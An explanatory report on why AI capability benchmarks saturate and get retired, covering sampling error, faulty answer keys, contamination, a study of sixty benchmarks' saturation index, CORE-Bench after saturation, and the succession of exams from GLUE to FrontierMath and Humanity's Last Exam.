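# Why AI capability benchmarks saturate and get retired, and whether a revisable public measure of progress toward AGI can last

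## What a capability benchmark is and how it stops being useful

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare what AI systems can do. The tasks may be exam questions, photographs to label, programs to repair or games to play. ImageNet, one of the best known, contains more than 14 million images, and a system scores well by correctly naming what they show.

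Most benchmarks have a short useful life. The best score on ImageNet reached 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points the next year, according to *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) with one of its research directors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual course for tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers build a test on which current models score below 50%. Scores climb and then level off, often around 90–95%. Users blame the remaining errors on faults in the test and move on to a harder one. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest score the test allows that their results no longer separate them. It is retired when its makers or users stop reporting it.

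### The parts of a benchmark

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. In MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a 2020 exam for language models, an item is a question with four options on a subject such as law or virology, and the reference answer is one letter. The scoring rule gives a point for each matching letter and averages over all the items, so random guessing scores about 25%. Other tasks need more elaborate rules. For a programming item, the makers can write tests that the finished code must pass. Evaluators often have a second language model grade long written answers against a list of criteria. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking a sample of the second model's grades against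 human judgement.

Many benchmarks also come with a human baseline, the score of people who took the same test. Without one, it is hard to tell whether 10% is a poor score or an impressive one. Systems can score above the baseline, and those that do can still differ from one another. By early 2023, the best system in a contest on answering questions about images had reached 84.3%, compared with about 80% for people.

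A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and sets limits on time or cost. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that more computing effort per question generally raises scores. Accepting the best of several attempts generally does too. Scores can also depend on which company hosts the model, because hosts run the same model under different settings.

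A benchmark's items are meant to measure something, such as "mathematical reasoning", which specialists call the construct. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures its construct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that when validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading".

Several groups use benchmark scores. Machine-learning researchers justify a new method largely by beating the previous best result on a relevant benchmark, a custom that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), borrowing the phrase, calls an "iron rule". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US standards agency issued in January 2026, is meant for developers, outside evaluators and organisations deciding which system to buy or deploy. A company deciding whether to release a model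 may need to know whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Regulators also have an interest, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Forecasters use past results to project future progress. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee projected from one series of measurements that AI would complete week-long programming tasks during 2027.

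These uses have different requirements. A buyer choosing between two models this week needs a test on which their scores differ. A forecaster needs results from 2020 and 2026 on a single scale, which a series of short-lived tests does not provide.

### Sampling error

Even a faultless test gives only an estimate. Its items are a few hundred or a few thousand out of all the questions its makers might have written, and another draw would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent right-or-wrong items correctly, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical size of the luck in it, is

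√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a model scores 80% on 500 items, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

Now a second model scores 82%. Its standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 2.5 points. The two-point lead is smaller than that and may well be chance. Because both models answered the same items, evaluators can estimate the gap more precisely by comparing them question by question, which removes the variation from items that were easy or hard for both. If the two models' item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap falls to about 1.75 points. The lead would still have to be about 3.4 points to be significant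 at the usual level. The test would need roughly 1,500 items for a two-point lead to be significant.

Real tests are often less precise than the formula suggests. Many reading tests include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to miss them all. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one such test, DROP. Published rankings seldom account for this uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software tool for comparing model scores, re-analysed one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

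The margin also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy across all similar questions. Most claims about what a model can do concern the wider set. The chance selection of questions adds uncertainty only to accuracy across that set, so two models can differ reliably on the exact questions while the evidence for a wider difference remains weak.

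Models are harder to tell apart near the top of the scale. At 95% on 500 items, the standard error is still about one point, and all better models must score within the remaining five points.

### Four ways a test wears out

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built a statistical index of saturation. They consider saturation a problem only when it does not reflect mastery of the task, but a high score alone does not show what produced it.

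The simplest way a benchmark stops being useful is that models master the skill it tests. Suppose a benchmark consists of 1,000 restaurant bills to add up. The answer key is correct, and new models get every bill right, including bills that nobody has seen before. The benchmark can no longer rank these models because they can all do the job. Something like this happened with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87%. This is a good outcome, because the benchmark was meant to encourage that skill and its users have lost only a way to rank systems. They can move to a harder test and keep the old one to check that later models have not lost the skill.

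People can declare a benchmark mastered too early, though. Vendrow and colleagues took samples from fifteen older benchmarks, most of them widely considered saturated, and removed or corrected the faulty items so that a perfect score was possible. On most of the cleaned tests, no leading model of January 2025 achieved one. Some failures were systematic. When asked which of two events happened later, several models chose the earlier one more than 85% of the time. Errors in the original tests had hidden these weaknesses, because people blamed the last few lost points on faulty questions.

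Benchmark answer keys often contain mistakes. If the key to a 200-question chemistry test is wrong on 12 questions, a perfect chemist gets 188 points, or 94%. This is the test's noise ceiling, the highest score an honest solver could reach. A model that scores 97% must have reproduced at least six of the mistakes. MMLU also has a noise ceiling. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, based on a review of 5,700 questions by 14 experts. In the virology section, the figure was 57%. The official answer to one virology question is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Lee puts the honest limit near 93% and notes that frontier models, the most capable of their time, have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. The limit is approximate because a good solver may still guess what the author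 of an ambiguous question had in mind.

Such errors also distort the ranking of models that score below the ceiling. When Gema and colleagues dropped the faulty virology questions, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to a tie for first. The remedy here is to correct the answer key, remove the questions that can't be fixed and score the models again. Vendrow and colleagues found a way to look for faulty questions with little human effort, by giving every question to several models and having a person inspect each one that at least one model gets wrong. The method misses faulty questions on which all the models agree with the key.

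Contamination is a different problem, in which a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Suppose a group of historians publishes 300 quiz questions with answers on a website, and a year later a developer trains a model on web text that includes the page. The model scores 92% on the quiz but only 71% on 300 new questions by the same historians. The evaluator needs questions the model was not trained on, since correcting the answer key would not help. These can be new questions or a private test set, which the makers do not publish. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported that the US agency began a programme of this kind in July 2026, using unreleased data to test models that developers volunteer.

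Some test questions do get into training data word for word. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data, and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test. (The developers have since fixed the error.) Reworded copies are harder to catch. For every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, they also found training text that posed the same task in other words, and no standard filter removed more than 6.5% of such pairs. Training on reworded items from half of a reasoning test, at about their natural rate, raised scores on the *other* half by 10 to 11 points, while scores on related tests mostly did not change. Private questions written in the same way as public ones may therefore give inflated scores too.

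The fourth way is similar, but nobody leaks anything. Suppose a company knows that customers will judge its next model by a multiple-choice biology exam. Its staff keep the exam's questions out of the training data, but they buy 100,000 practice questions in the same style. They also try several mixtures of training text and choose the one that produces the best exam score. The model gains ten points, but the biologists who use it in the laboratory notice no change. When people use a measure as a target, it stops measuring well. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists it among the standard objections to competitions on a fixed test.

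Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured how much such preparation can matter in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared 56 models, adjusting for the amount of computing used to train each. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The advantage disappeared when every model received the same extra training on the relevant type of material. Among the older models alone, those given the extra training beat those without it by a similar margin. This is good evidence that practice with the type of task accounted for most of the difference on these two tests, among models of that period.

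The three researchers do not regard such practice as cheating, and they propose training all models equally on the task before testing them. This costs money and requires suitable practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adds that results on reasoning tasks depend on the practice set chosen. Another remedy is to change the kind of task. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) cites IFBench, a test on which models trained on a small set of checkable instructions did poorly on new kinds of instructions.

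Fixing one fault in a benchmark can leave another in place. If the answer key contains errors, the benchmark still has a noise ceiling even when its questions are secret. Correcting the key does not undo a model's earlier exposure to the questions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes the same problem in coding benchmarks, where a new task can have weak tests, and the training data can contain the solution even to a well-tested task. It recommends checking for each fault separately.

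### What the makers can revise

A benchmark's makers can change its items, its scoring method or the definition of what it measures. Each of these changes affects comparisons with older results differently.

New questions rarely match the old ones in difficulty. If a model scores 90% on last year's questions and 60% on this year's, it may have memorised the old set, or the new set may be harder, and evaluators can't tell which from the two scores alone. Linking can help. Evaluators run some of the same models on both sets, or reuse some old questions in the new set, and use the overlap to place all the scores on one scale.

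The scoring method covers everything that turns a model's work into a number: the answer key, the grader, the number of attempts and the conditions the harness imposes. If evaluators have kept the models' full answers, they can apply a corrected key to them years later. But a new harness requires them to run the old models again, which is possible only if those models are still available.

The most disruptive change to a benchmark is a new definition of the capability it measures. Suppose the makers of a biology exam decide that competence in biology should mean the ability to plan an experiment. Regrading old multiple-choice answers won't show how well earlier models could have done that. The problem is acute for measures of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), because researchers disagree about how to define AGI and may well change the definition as they learn more. Here,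 AGI means AI about as capable as people across the range of mental work.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to raise a benchmark's main version number when its design changes significantly, and the smaller numbers for additions and bug fixes, so that anyone can trace a score to the exact test that produced it. But labelling the versions doesn't make their scores comparable. A measure that never changes eventually stops being useful, while scores on one that changes often may rise almost entirely because of the revisions. Can a measure change its items, its scoring and even its definition, and still show progress over time?

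## Which benchmarks last: a study of sixty

A measure that keeps changing is worth the trouble only if fixed tests become obsolete whatever their makers do. If some designs stayed useful for a decade, other makers could copy them. Akhtar and colleagues looked for such designs by comparing 60 text benchmarks that AI developers use.

The researchers began with 61 model cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. These documents cited 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept those that appeared in at least five documents, used only text, had a clear scoring procedure and had recent results for several models. They then searched highly cited papers and added some kinds of test that were scarce on the list, such as multilingual ones. A team of 23 recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including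 its age, its number of items, how its makers wrote the questions and whether anyone could download them.

### An index of crowding at the top

The study distinguishes saturation from stagnation. A benchmark has stagnated if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but still well below the highest score the test seems to allow. Suppose the five best models all score about 30% on a test of legal reasoning. No model has mastered the task, and a new kind of model could spread the scores out again. In slides on the study, Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a case where stagnation ended after a technical breakthrough.

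The index compares the best model's score, *s*₁, with the *k*-th best, *s*ₖ, where *k* is normally 5. It divides the gap by the standard error of the gap:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*ₖ) / √( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*ₖ(1 − *s*ₖ)/*m* )

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

Here *m* is the effective number of items. The usual formula for sampling error uses the actual number, *n*, but the researchers use its square root, *n*^0.5, so that the size of a test does not dominate the result. *S* is 1 when the first and fifth scores are identical and falls toward 0 as they separate. Values of 0.9 or more count as very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, and anything smaller as very low.

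The researchers use the best score so far in place of an estimate of the test's ceiling, so five models stuck at 30% can produce as high an index as five models at 98%. LiveBench, a general test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top score is only about 79%. By the study's definitions this is stagnation, but the index places LiveBench in the "very high saturation" band.

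### What the exponent does

If the best model scores 80.9% on a 500-item benchmark and the fifth scores 78.0%, the gap is 2.9 percentage points. The calculation uses the square root of 500, about 22.4, as the number of items, so the standard error of the gap is √((0.809 × 0.191 + 0.780 × 0.220)/22.4), or about 12.1 points. This gives *R* ≈ 0.24 and *S* ≈ 0.94, which is very high saturation. Using all 500 items would give a standard error of about 2.6 points, *R* ≈ 1.14 and *S* ≈ 0.28, which is low saturation.

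In general, using the full test size multiplies *R* by the fourth root of *n*, which raises *S* to the power √*n*. The table applies this to five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as examples. Math-500 contains mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from specialists.

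| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | *S* with √*n* | *S* with *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | under 0.001 (very low) |

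All five benchmarks change category, but their order stays the same. The order can never change between tests of equal size, but it can between tests of very different sizes, because the full count lowers the index of a large test much more than that of a small one. The index is a reasonable guide to which of two benchmarks of similar size is more crowded at the top, but a poor guide to how many benchmarks are saturated, because that number depends on an arbitrary exponent.

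For large tests, using the square root of the test size seems to discard too much information. The study treats two scores as different if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an *S* of about 0.02. By that rule, the first and fifth models on Humanity's Last Exam are indistinguishable, even though they are 11.4 points apart on 2,500 questions. The ordinary formula, which uses the full test size, puts the gap at almost nine standard errors. But that formula has a problem too. If five equally good models were each tested on their own random questions, the first and last would typically be about 1.6 standard errors apart by chance. The index would then be about 0.07 and saturation would be classed as "low", even though the test could not separate the models at all.

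### Age and test size

With the square root, 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% are saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index is 0.51 for the newer group and 0.60 for the older one.

That is a small difference for such a large gap in age, and the trend was not statistically significant on its own. But in a regression that combined nine kinds of property, age and test size were the most consistent predictors. The regression accounted for about 88% of the variation in the index, though a close fit is easy to get with so many properties and only 60 benchmarks. The rate among young benchmarks is more informative, because if crowding at the top came mainly from slow exposure over many years, it should be rare in the first two.

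The study cannot estimate how long a benchmark lasts, because it used only one snapshot of each leaderboard. A 2018 test that saturated within a year looks the same in the data as one that did not saturate until 2025. Researchers would need to know when each test saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend collecting scores over time. The sample also favours successful tests. A benchmark that never caught on would not appear in five developers' documents, and neither would a very new one.

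Even a clear age trend would not establish why benchmarks saturate. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes the saturation of reasoning tests both to more capable models and to the likely presence of test data in training. Model capability and the chance that test data is in training both increase as a benchmark ages, so an index built from top scores cannot separate their effects.

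Larger tests had lower saturation, but the formula guarantees part of that result. In the worked example, if the scores stay at 80.9% and 78.0% and the test grows from 500 items to 5,000, *S* falls from 0.94 to 0.83 even though the models have not changed. The advice to write more items is sound because a larger test measures more precisely, but this follows from the arithmetic of sampling, and the 60 benchmarks add little independent support.

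### Private tests and other safeguards

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and their slides list the idea that private test sets prevent saturation as a myth.

Fewer than ten of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show whether private tests saturate at a different rate from public ones. Even with eight, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups' saturation rates would be about 37 percentage points in each direction. A sample of this size might well miss a large difference, whether private tests saturated more often or less.

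Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether private test sets work, because they are meant to make high scores believable, not to stop models from mastering the task. Suppose a public and a private version of an exam both reach 95% in the same year. The index treats them alike, but only the private result rules out memorised answers. Even that result may be inflated if the models trained on similar questions, as the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues suggests. A fair trial of private tests would compare each model's scores on public questions and matched private ones.

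The study's other null results differ in strength. Benchmarks with open-ended answers saturated about as often as those with fixed choices. The groups were similar in size (31 and 28) and age, so this comparison is stronger than the one for private tests, though it could still have missed a difference of up to about 26 points. The 14 benchmarks with questions generated from templates did not differ significantly in saturation from the other 46 (*p* = 0.10), which is weak evidence in either direction. English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. The 40 benchmarks with documented errors or other faults were more saturated than the rest, but they were also about 20 months older.

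None of the safeguards has an effect large enough to stand out among 60 benchmarks. They may still help, but these results give reason to doubt that any single design choice will make a benchmark last.

### Two tests that were supposed to last

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues name BIG-Bench Hard and ARC-AGI as expert-designed tests that remained unsaturated despite long exposure.

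BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks from 2022, was already saturated a year before the study appeared. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard and that developers' latest reports no longer included it. The paper also reports that guessing alone earned a good score, because eight of the tasks had only two possible answers and five more had at most five, and that some questions had shortcuts. In a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever three line commands appeared.

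The disagreement probably comes from the leaderboards. Akhtar and colleagues note that many leaderboards do not include newly released models. When developers stop reporting a test, its leaderboard may keep the scores of older models, which are still well spread out. The benchmark would look healthy on the index because newer models' scores are missing.

ARC-AGI is a different case, because its makers replaced it. The study lists it as a single benchmark but cites both the 2019 original and the harder second version from 2025, so part of its apparent durability may be due to the newer test. The second version still had room for higher scores at the end of 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entry in a public contest scored 24% on the private questions, and that the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test,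 scored 37.6%. The makers released a third version in March 2026.

Neither example supports the idea that expert design gives lasting protection. The researchers also suggest continually updating a test, as the makers of Dynabench do by collecting new questions that fool current models. This may reduce memorisation, but LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both add new questions and are still in the saturated half of the sample.

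The usual response to saturation is to build a harder benchmark. For BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of the old test's 23 tasks with a more difficult one on a similar skill, and revised each new task until two reference models scored below 70%. Making the old questions longer did not always work. In one task, a reference model evaluated the lengthened true-or-false logic expressions with a line of Python. The best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% on the finished test, and the best reasoning model averaged 44.8%. The new test separated models again, but its scores are little help in comparing them with models tested on the old one.

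### What a saturated test can still measure

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that retiring a saturated benchmark and replacing it with a new one, a habit they call "retire-and-replace", wastes information. Their example is CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper. An agent is a model that works through many steps with software tools. In this test, it receives the paper's code and data and has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output.

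CORE-Bench went from hard to nearly solved in about a year. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent built on GPT-4o solved 22% of the 45 tasks and had only an 8.9% chance of solving a given task three times running. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% in the benchmark's own harness, according to *CORE Agent*, a page of Princeton University's public leaderboard. Nicholas Carlini then submitted a setup based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, that scored close to the maximum once a few grading errors were fixed.

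Nadgir and colleagues studied six things other than accuracy: shortcuts and faulty tasks, performance in new fields, cost, reliability, the separate effects of the model and the harness, and the help an agent gives people.

The team first checked the records of what agents had done on each task and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and usable shortcuts in 20; four tasks had both. In one task, an agent could guess the label of a line on a graph from its colour, because the plotting software assigns colours in a standard order. Weaker agents had rarely exposed such faults, since they usually got stuck on incompatible software versions before they reached the faulty part. The team removed 16 tasks, corrected others and added ten new ones to make a 39-task version, CORE-Bench v1.1. The best agent scored 100% on it, and the next four each scored 97.4%. So the high scores had not depended on the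 faults, though nobody could have known this from the original test.

Models still differed widely in cost on the corrected tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex and a version of GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4%, but the first cost about 60% less. A customer with thousands of papers to check would care more about that saving than about another point of accuracy. Cost differences also appear before a test is saturated. In 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, reported that OpenAI's o3 solved 24% of the original tasks for $120 and GPT-5 solved 27% for $32.

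To study reliability, the researchers ran five agents five more times and asked each how confident it was in its answers. The agents succeeded on 93% of attempts but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence fell when commands failed along the way, although failed commands were unrelated to eventual success. None of the agents was better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The accuracy scores did not reveal this weakness, which is serious in a tool that people might leave to work alone.

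The choice of harness mattered more than the choice among leading models. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex CLI but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own harness. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in CORE-Agent, with 100%, and scored 82.1% in another harness, OpenCode. Equal totals could also reflect different abilities. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of the difference came from how agents handled broken code. Attempts to fix the specific fault succeeded 95% of the time, while attempts to rewrite the program from scratch succeeded 68% of the time.

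Even the version of a harness affected scores. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in one release of Codex CLI than in a later one. Scores from different years may therefore not be comparable even on an unchanged set of tasks, because the software around the model may have changed.

The remaining two studies needed new material. To test performance in new fields, the researchers wrote and checked 19 tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science. Agents scored between 84% and 100%, so their skill carried over well. The paper also reports that the top five were statistically indistinguishable, but this means very little because, with only 19 tasks, the index's rule would have counted a gap of up to about 29 points as no difference.

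To measure how much agents help people, five of the paper's authors tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. Sessions without an agent lasted 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, since five of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit and none of the others did. In 19 of the sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after setup. The participants knew which condition they were in and had an interest in the result, and they chose papers whose code should run in under 45 minutes. The machine-learning papers had all won awards and may have been unusually well documented. A factor of two is plausible for papers like these, but five people are too few to support a general estimate.

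The case against automatic retirement is strongest for cost, reliability and the choice of harness, because the researchers measured all three on the corrected version of the saturated test. The trial with people is valuable, but it did not use the benchmark and would have been just as informative without it. None of this helps anyone who needs to know which leading model is most capable. Nadgir and colleagues accept that harder tests may serve developers who compete on accuracy.

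### Deciding in advance when to stop

Akhtar and colleagues propose that benchmarks come with criteria for revising or retiring them once the saturation index stays above a high threshold. Setting these criteria early would make it harder for a developer to abandon a test because its own model did badly, or to keep promoting one because its model came first. It would also help regulators. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues warn that officials often cannot update a list of approved tests as fast as the tests go stale. They consider saturation on a test with known flaws the worst case, because it suggests that a question about what models can do has been settled. They would like a live monitor of saturation across benchmarks.

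The study's cases show that a rule for retiring benchmarks would need a stated exponent, since a threshold of 0.9 would retire Math-500 under one choice of exponent and keep it in use under another. The rule would also need a separate estimate of the noise ceiling, or it would retire LiveBench at 79% while there was still much to learn from it. Finally, it would have to require fresh scores from current models, because with an old leaderboard BIG-Bench Hard might never have triggered it.

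The rule could also specify which use of a benchmark is ending. CORE-Bench's makers, for example, could stop ranking models by accuracy on it but keep reporting costs and repeated-run results, listing the harness version beside each score.

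## Ever harder exams, from GLUE to unsolved mathematics

Since 2018, researchers have replaced each saturated test with a harder one, moving from pairs of everyday sentences to research problems that no mathematician has solved.

### From sentence pairs to doctoral science

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing language tasks into one average score. In a typical item, the system reads two sentences, such as "The orchestra cancelled Friday's concert" and "The orchestra played on Friday", and decides whether the first implies the second. Other items ask whether a film review is favourable. *GLUE* included tasks with little training data to favour systems that carried knowledge of language from one task to another. The best early system averaged about 70 out of 100, and people averaged 87.1. By mid-2019 the leading system scored 88.4.

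Some of the same researchers had already published a replacement, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. They kept two of GLUE's hardest tasks and added new ones, including a choice between two possible causes of an event. People averaged 89.8 on SuperGLUE, and the best system at launch scored 71.5. Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 90.3 in January 2021.

Unlike GLUE and SuperGLUE, which supplied training examples for every task, MMLU (September 2020) gave models at most a handful of examples and tested what they had already learned from general text. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, against an estimated 89.8% for specialists answering in their own fields. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and frontier models have clustered near the exam's noise ceiling since 2024.

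Two successors kept the multiple-choice format. MMLU-Pro (June 2024) has up to ten options per question instead of four, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 25% to about 10%. It has no human baseline, and GPT-4o initially scored 72.6%. GPQA (November 2023) has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people with or studying for doctorates and meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with web access and typically more than half an hour spent on each question. GPT-4 scored 39%. Two years later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on Diamond, the 198-question subset that most evaluators use.

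Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of a company that compares models, now lists both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond under "Legacy Evaluations".

### The last exam and the mathematicians' exam

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 specialists from over 500 institutions wrote its questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Neuroscience News' *Humanity’s Last Exam* mentions questions on ancient Palmyrene inscriptions and on tiny anatomical structures in birds. Most questions need a short written answer that a program can check against an answer key. The leading models of the time scored below 10%. The makers did not have people sit the whole exam, and no one person could be an expert in all of its more than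 100 subjects.

At launch, the abstract of *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) described a set of 3,000 questions meant to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". When *Nature* published the work a year later, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), that sentence no longer included the word "final", and the exam had 2,500 questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its index of model capability with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

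Epoch AI's FrontierMath, announced in November 2024, covers only mathematics, but in more depth. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. One public problem, reprinted in *Sample Problems in FrontierMath*, builds on the order of a number *a* modulo a prime *p*, which is the smallest positive exponent *o* for which *a*ᵒ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. Solving it takes pages of theory, and the answer is a single whole number. A model submits its answer as a short Python function, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* allows it a million tokens (word fragments) per problem and a tool for running code.

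Models scored under 2% on FrontierMath at launch. In 2025 Epoch gave eight teams of mathematicians and students a few hours with a selection of the problems. The average team solved 19%, a baseline for people working quickly and partly outside their fields. Epoch also added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison from October 2025, reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 unpublished ones, or 13%. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5 at 88% eight months later, on a corrected version of the tier. Because only 41 unpublished problems remain, the 95% range around that score is about ten points on each side, so Tier 4 can no longer separate models that are close to the best.

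### Have useful lifetimes become shorter?

People who follow these exams often say that each one saturates faster than the last. The table gives a rough lifetime for each, from publication until the leading models' scores bunched together, passed the human baseline or had little room left to improve.

| Exam | Published | People (%) | Best at launch (%) | End of useful life | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
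| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | about 70 | mid-2019, at 88.4 | 14 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | 71.5 | January 2021, at 90.3 | 20 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 89.8 (estimate) | 43.9 | during 2024, at 88–93 | about 45 |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 65 | 39 | late 2025, above 90 (Diamond) | about 24 |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | none | 72.6 | late 2025, near 90 | about 17 |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | 19 (average team) | under 2 | June 2026, at 88 (Tier 4) | 19 |
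| HLE | January 2025 | none | under 10 | October 2026, replaced in an index | 21 |

The exams' lifetimes did not shorten over time. GLUE, the first exam, had the shortest, and MMLU, the third, had the longest by far. The other five lasted between 17 and 24 months. The end dates are judgements, and a different rule for choosing them could move several by half a year, but no reasonable rule would show a steady decline in lifetimes.

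The starting scores did change. Systems scored about 70% on GLUE at the start and it lasted 14 months, while FrontierMath had to start with scores below 2% to last 19 months. Over each exam's useful life, the best score rose by about 18 points on GLUE and about 86 on FrontierMath, even though the later FrontierMath score comes from its hardest tier. Epoch's corrections account for some of that rise. Exam makers have kept the lifetime roughly constant by writing much harder questions. This costs more each time, and it can continue only while someone can write hard enough questions and know the answers.

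For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) instead wrote prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. They grouped the 544 prompts in families of four related variants and ran each prompt repeatedly. The top five models were right on 96–98% of single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on every repetition and every related variant. Requiring consistency leaves more room for improvement without harder questions, though the best model already scores 92.4% on this stricter measure.

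### Wrong answers in hard exams

The answer keys of harder exams tend to contain more errors. Gema and colleagues estimated MMLU's error rate at about 6.5%. They published their relabelled questions as a separate set, MMLU-Redux, but most developers kept reporting scores on the original.

HLE has a higher error rate partly because its makers removed any question that a leading model answered correctly during testing. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key. The models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, so 190 of those remain. They almost never match a wrong key, so all 50 faulty questions remain too. The filter therefore raises the error rate from 5% to 50/240, or about 21%. Any exam filtered this way will have a larger share of faulty questions unless people carefully check those that remain.

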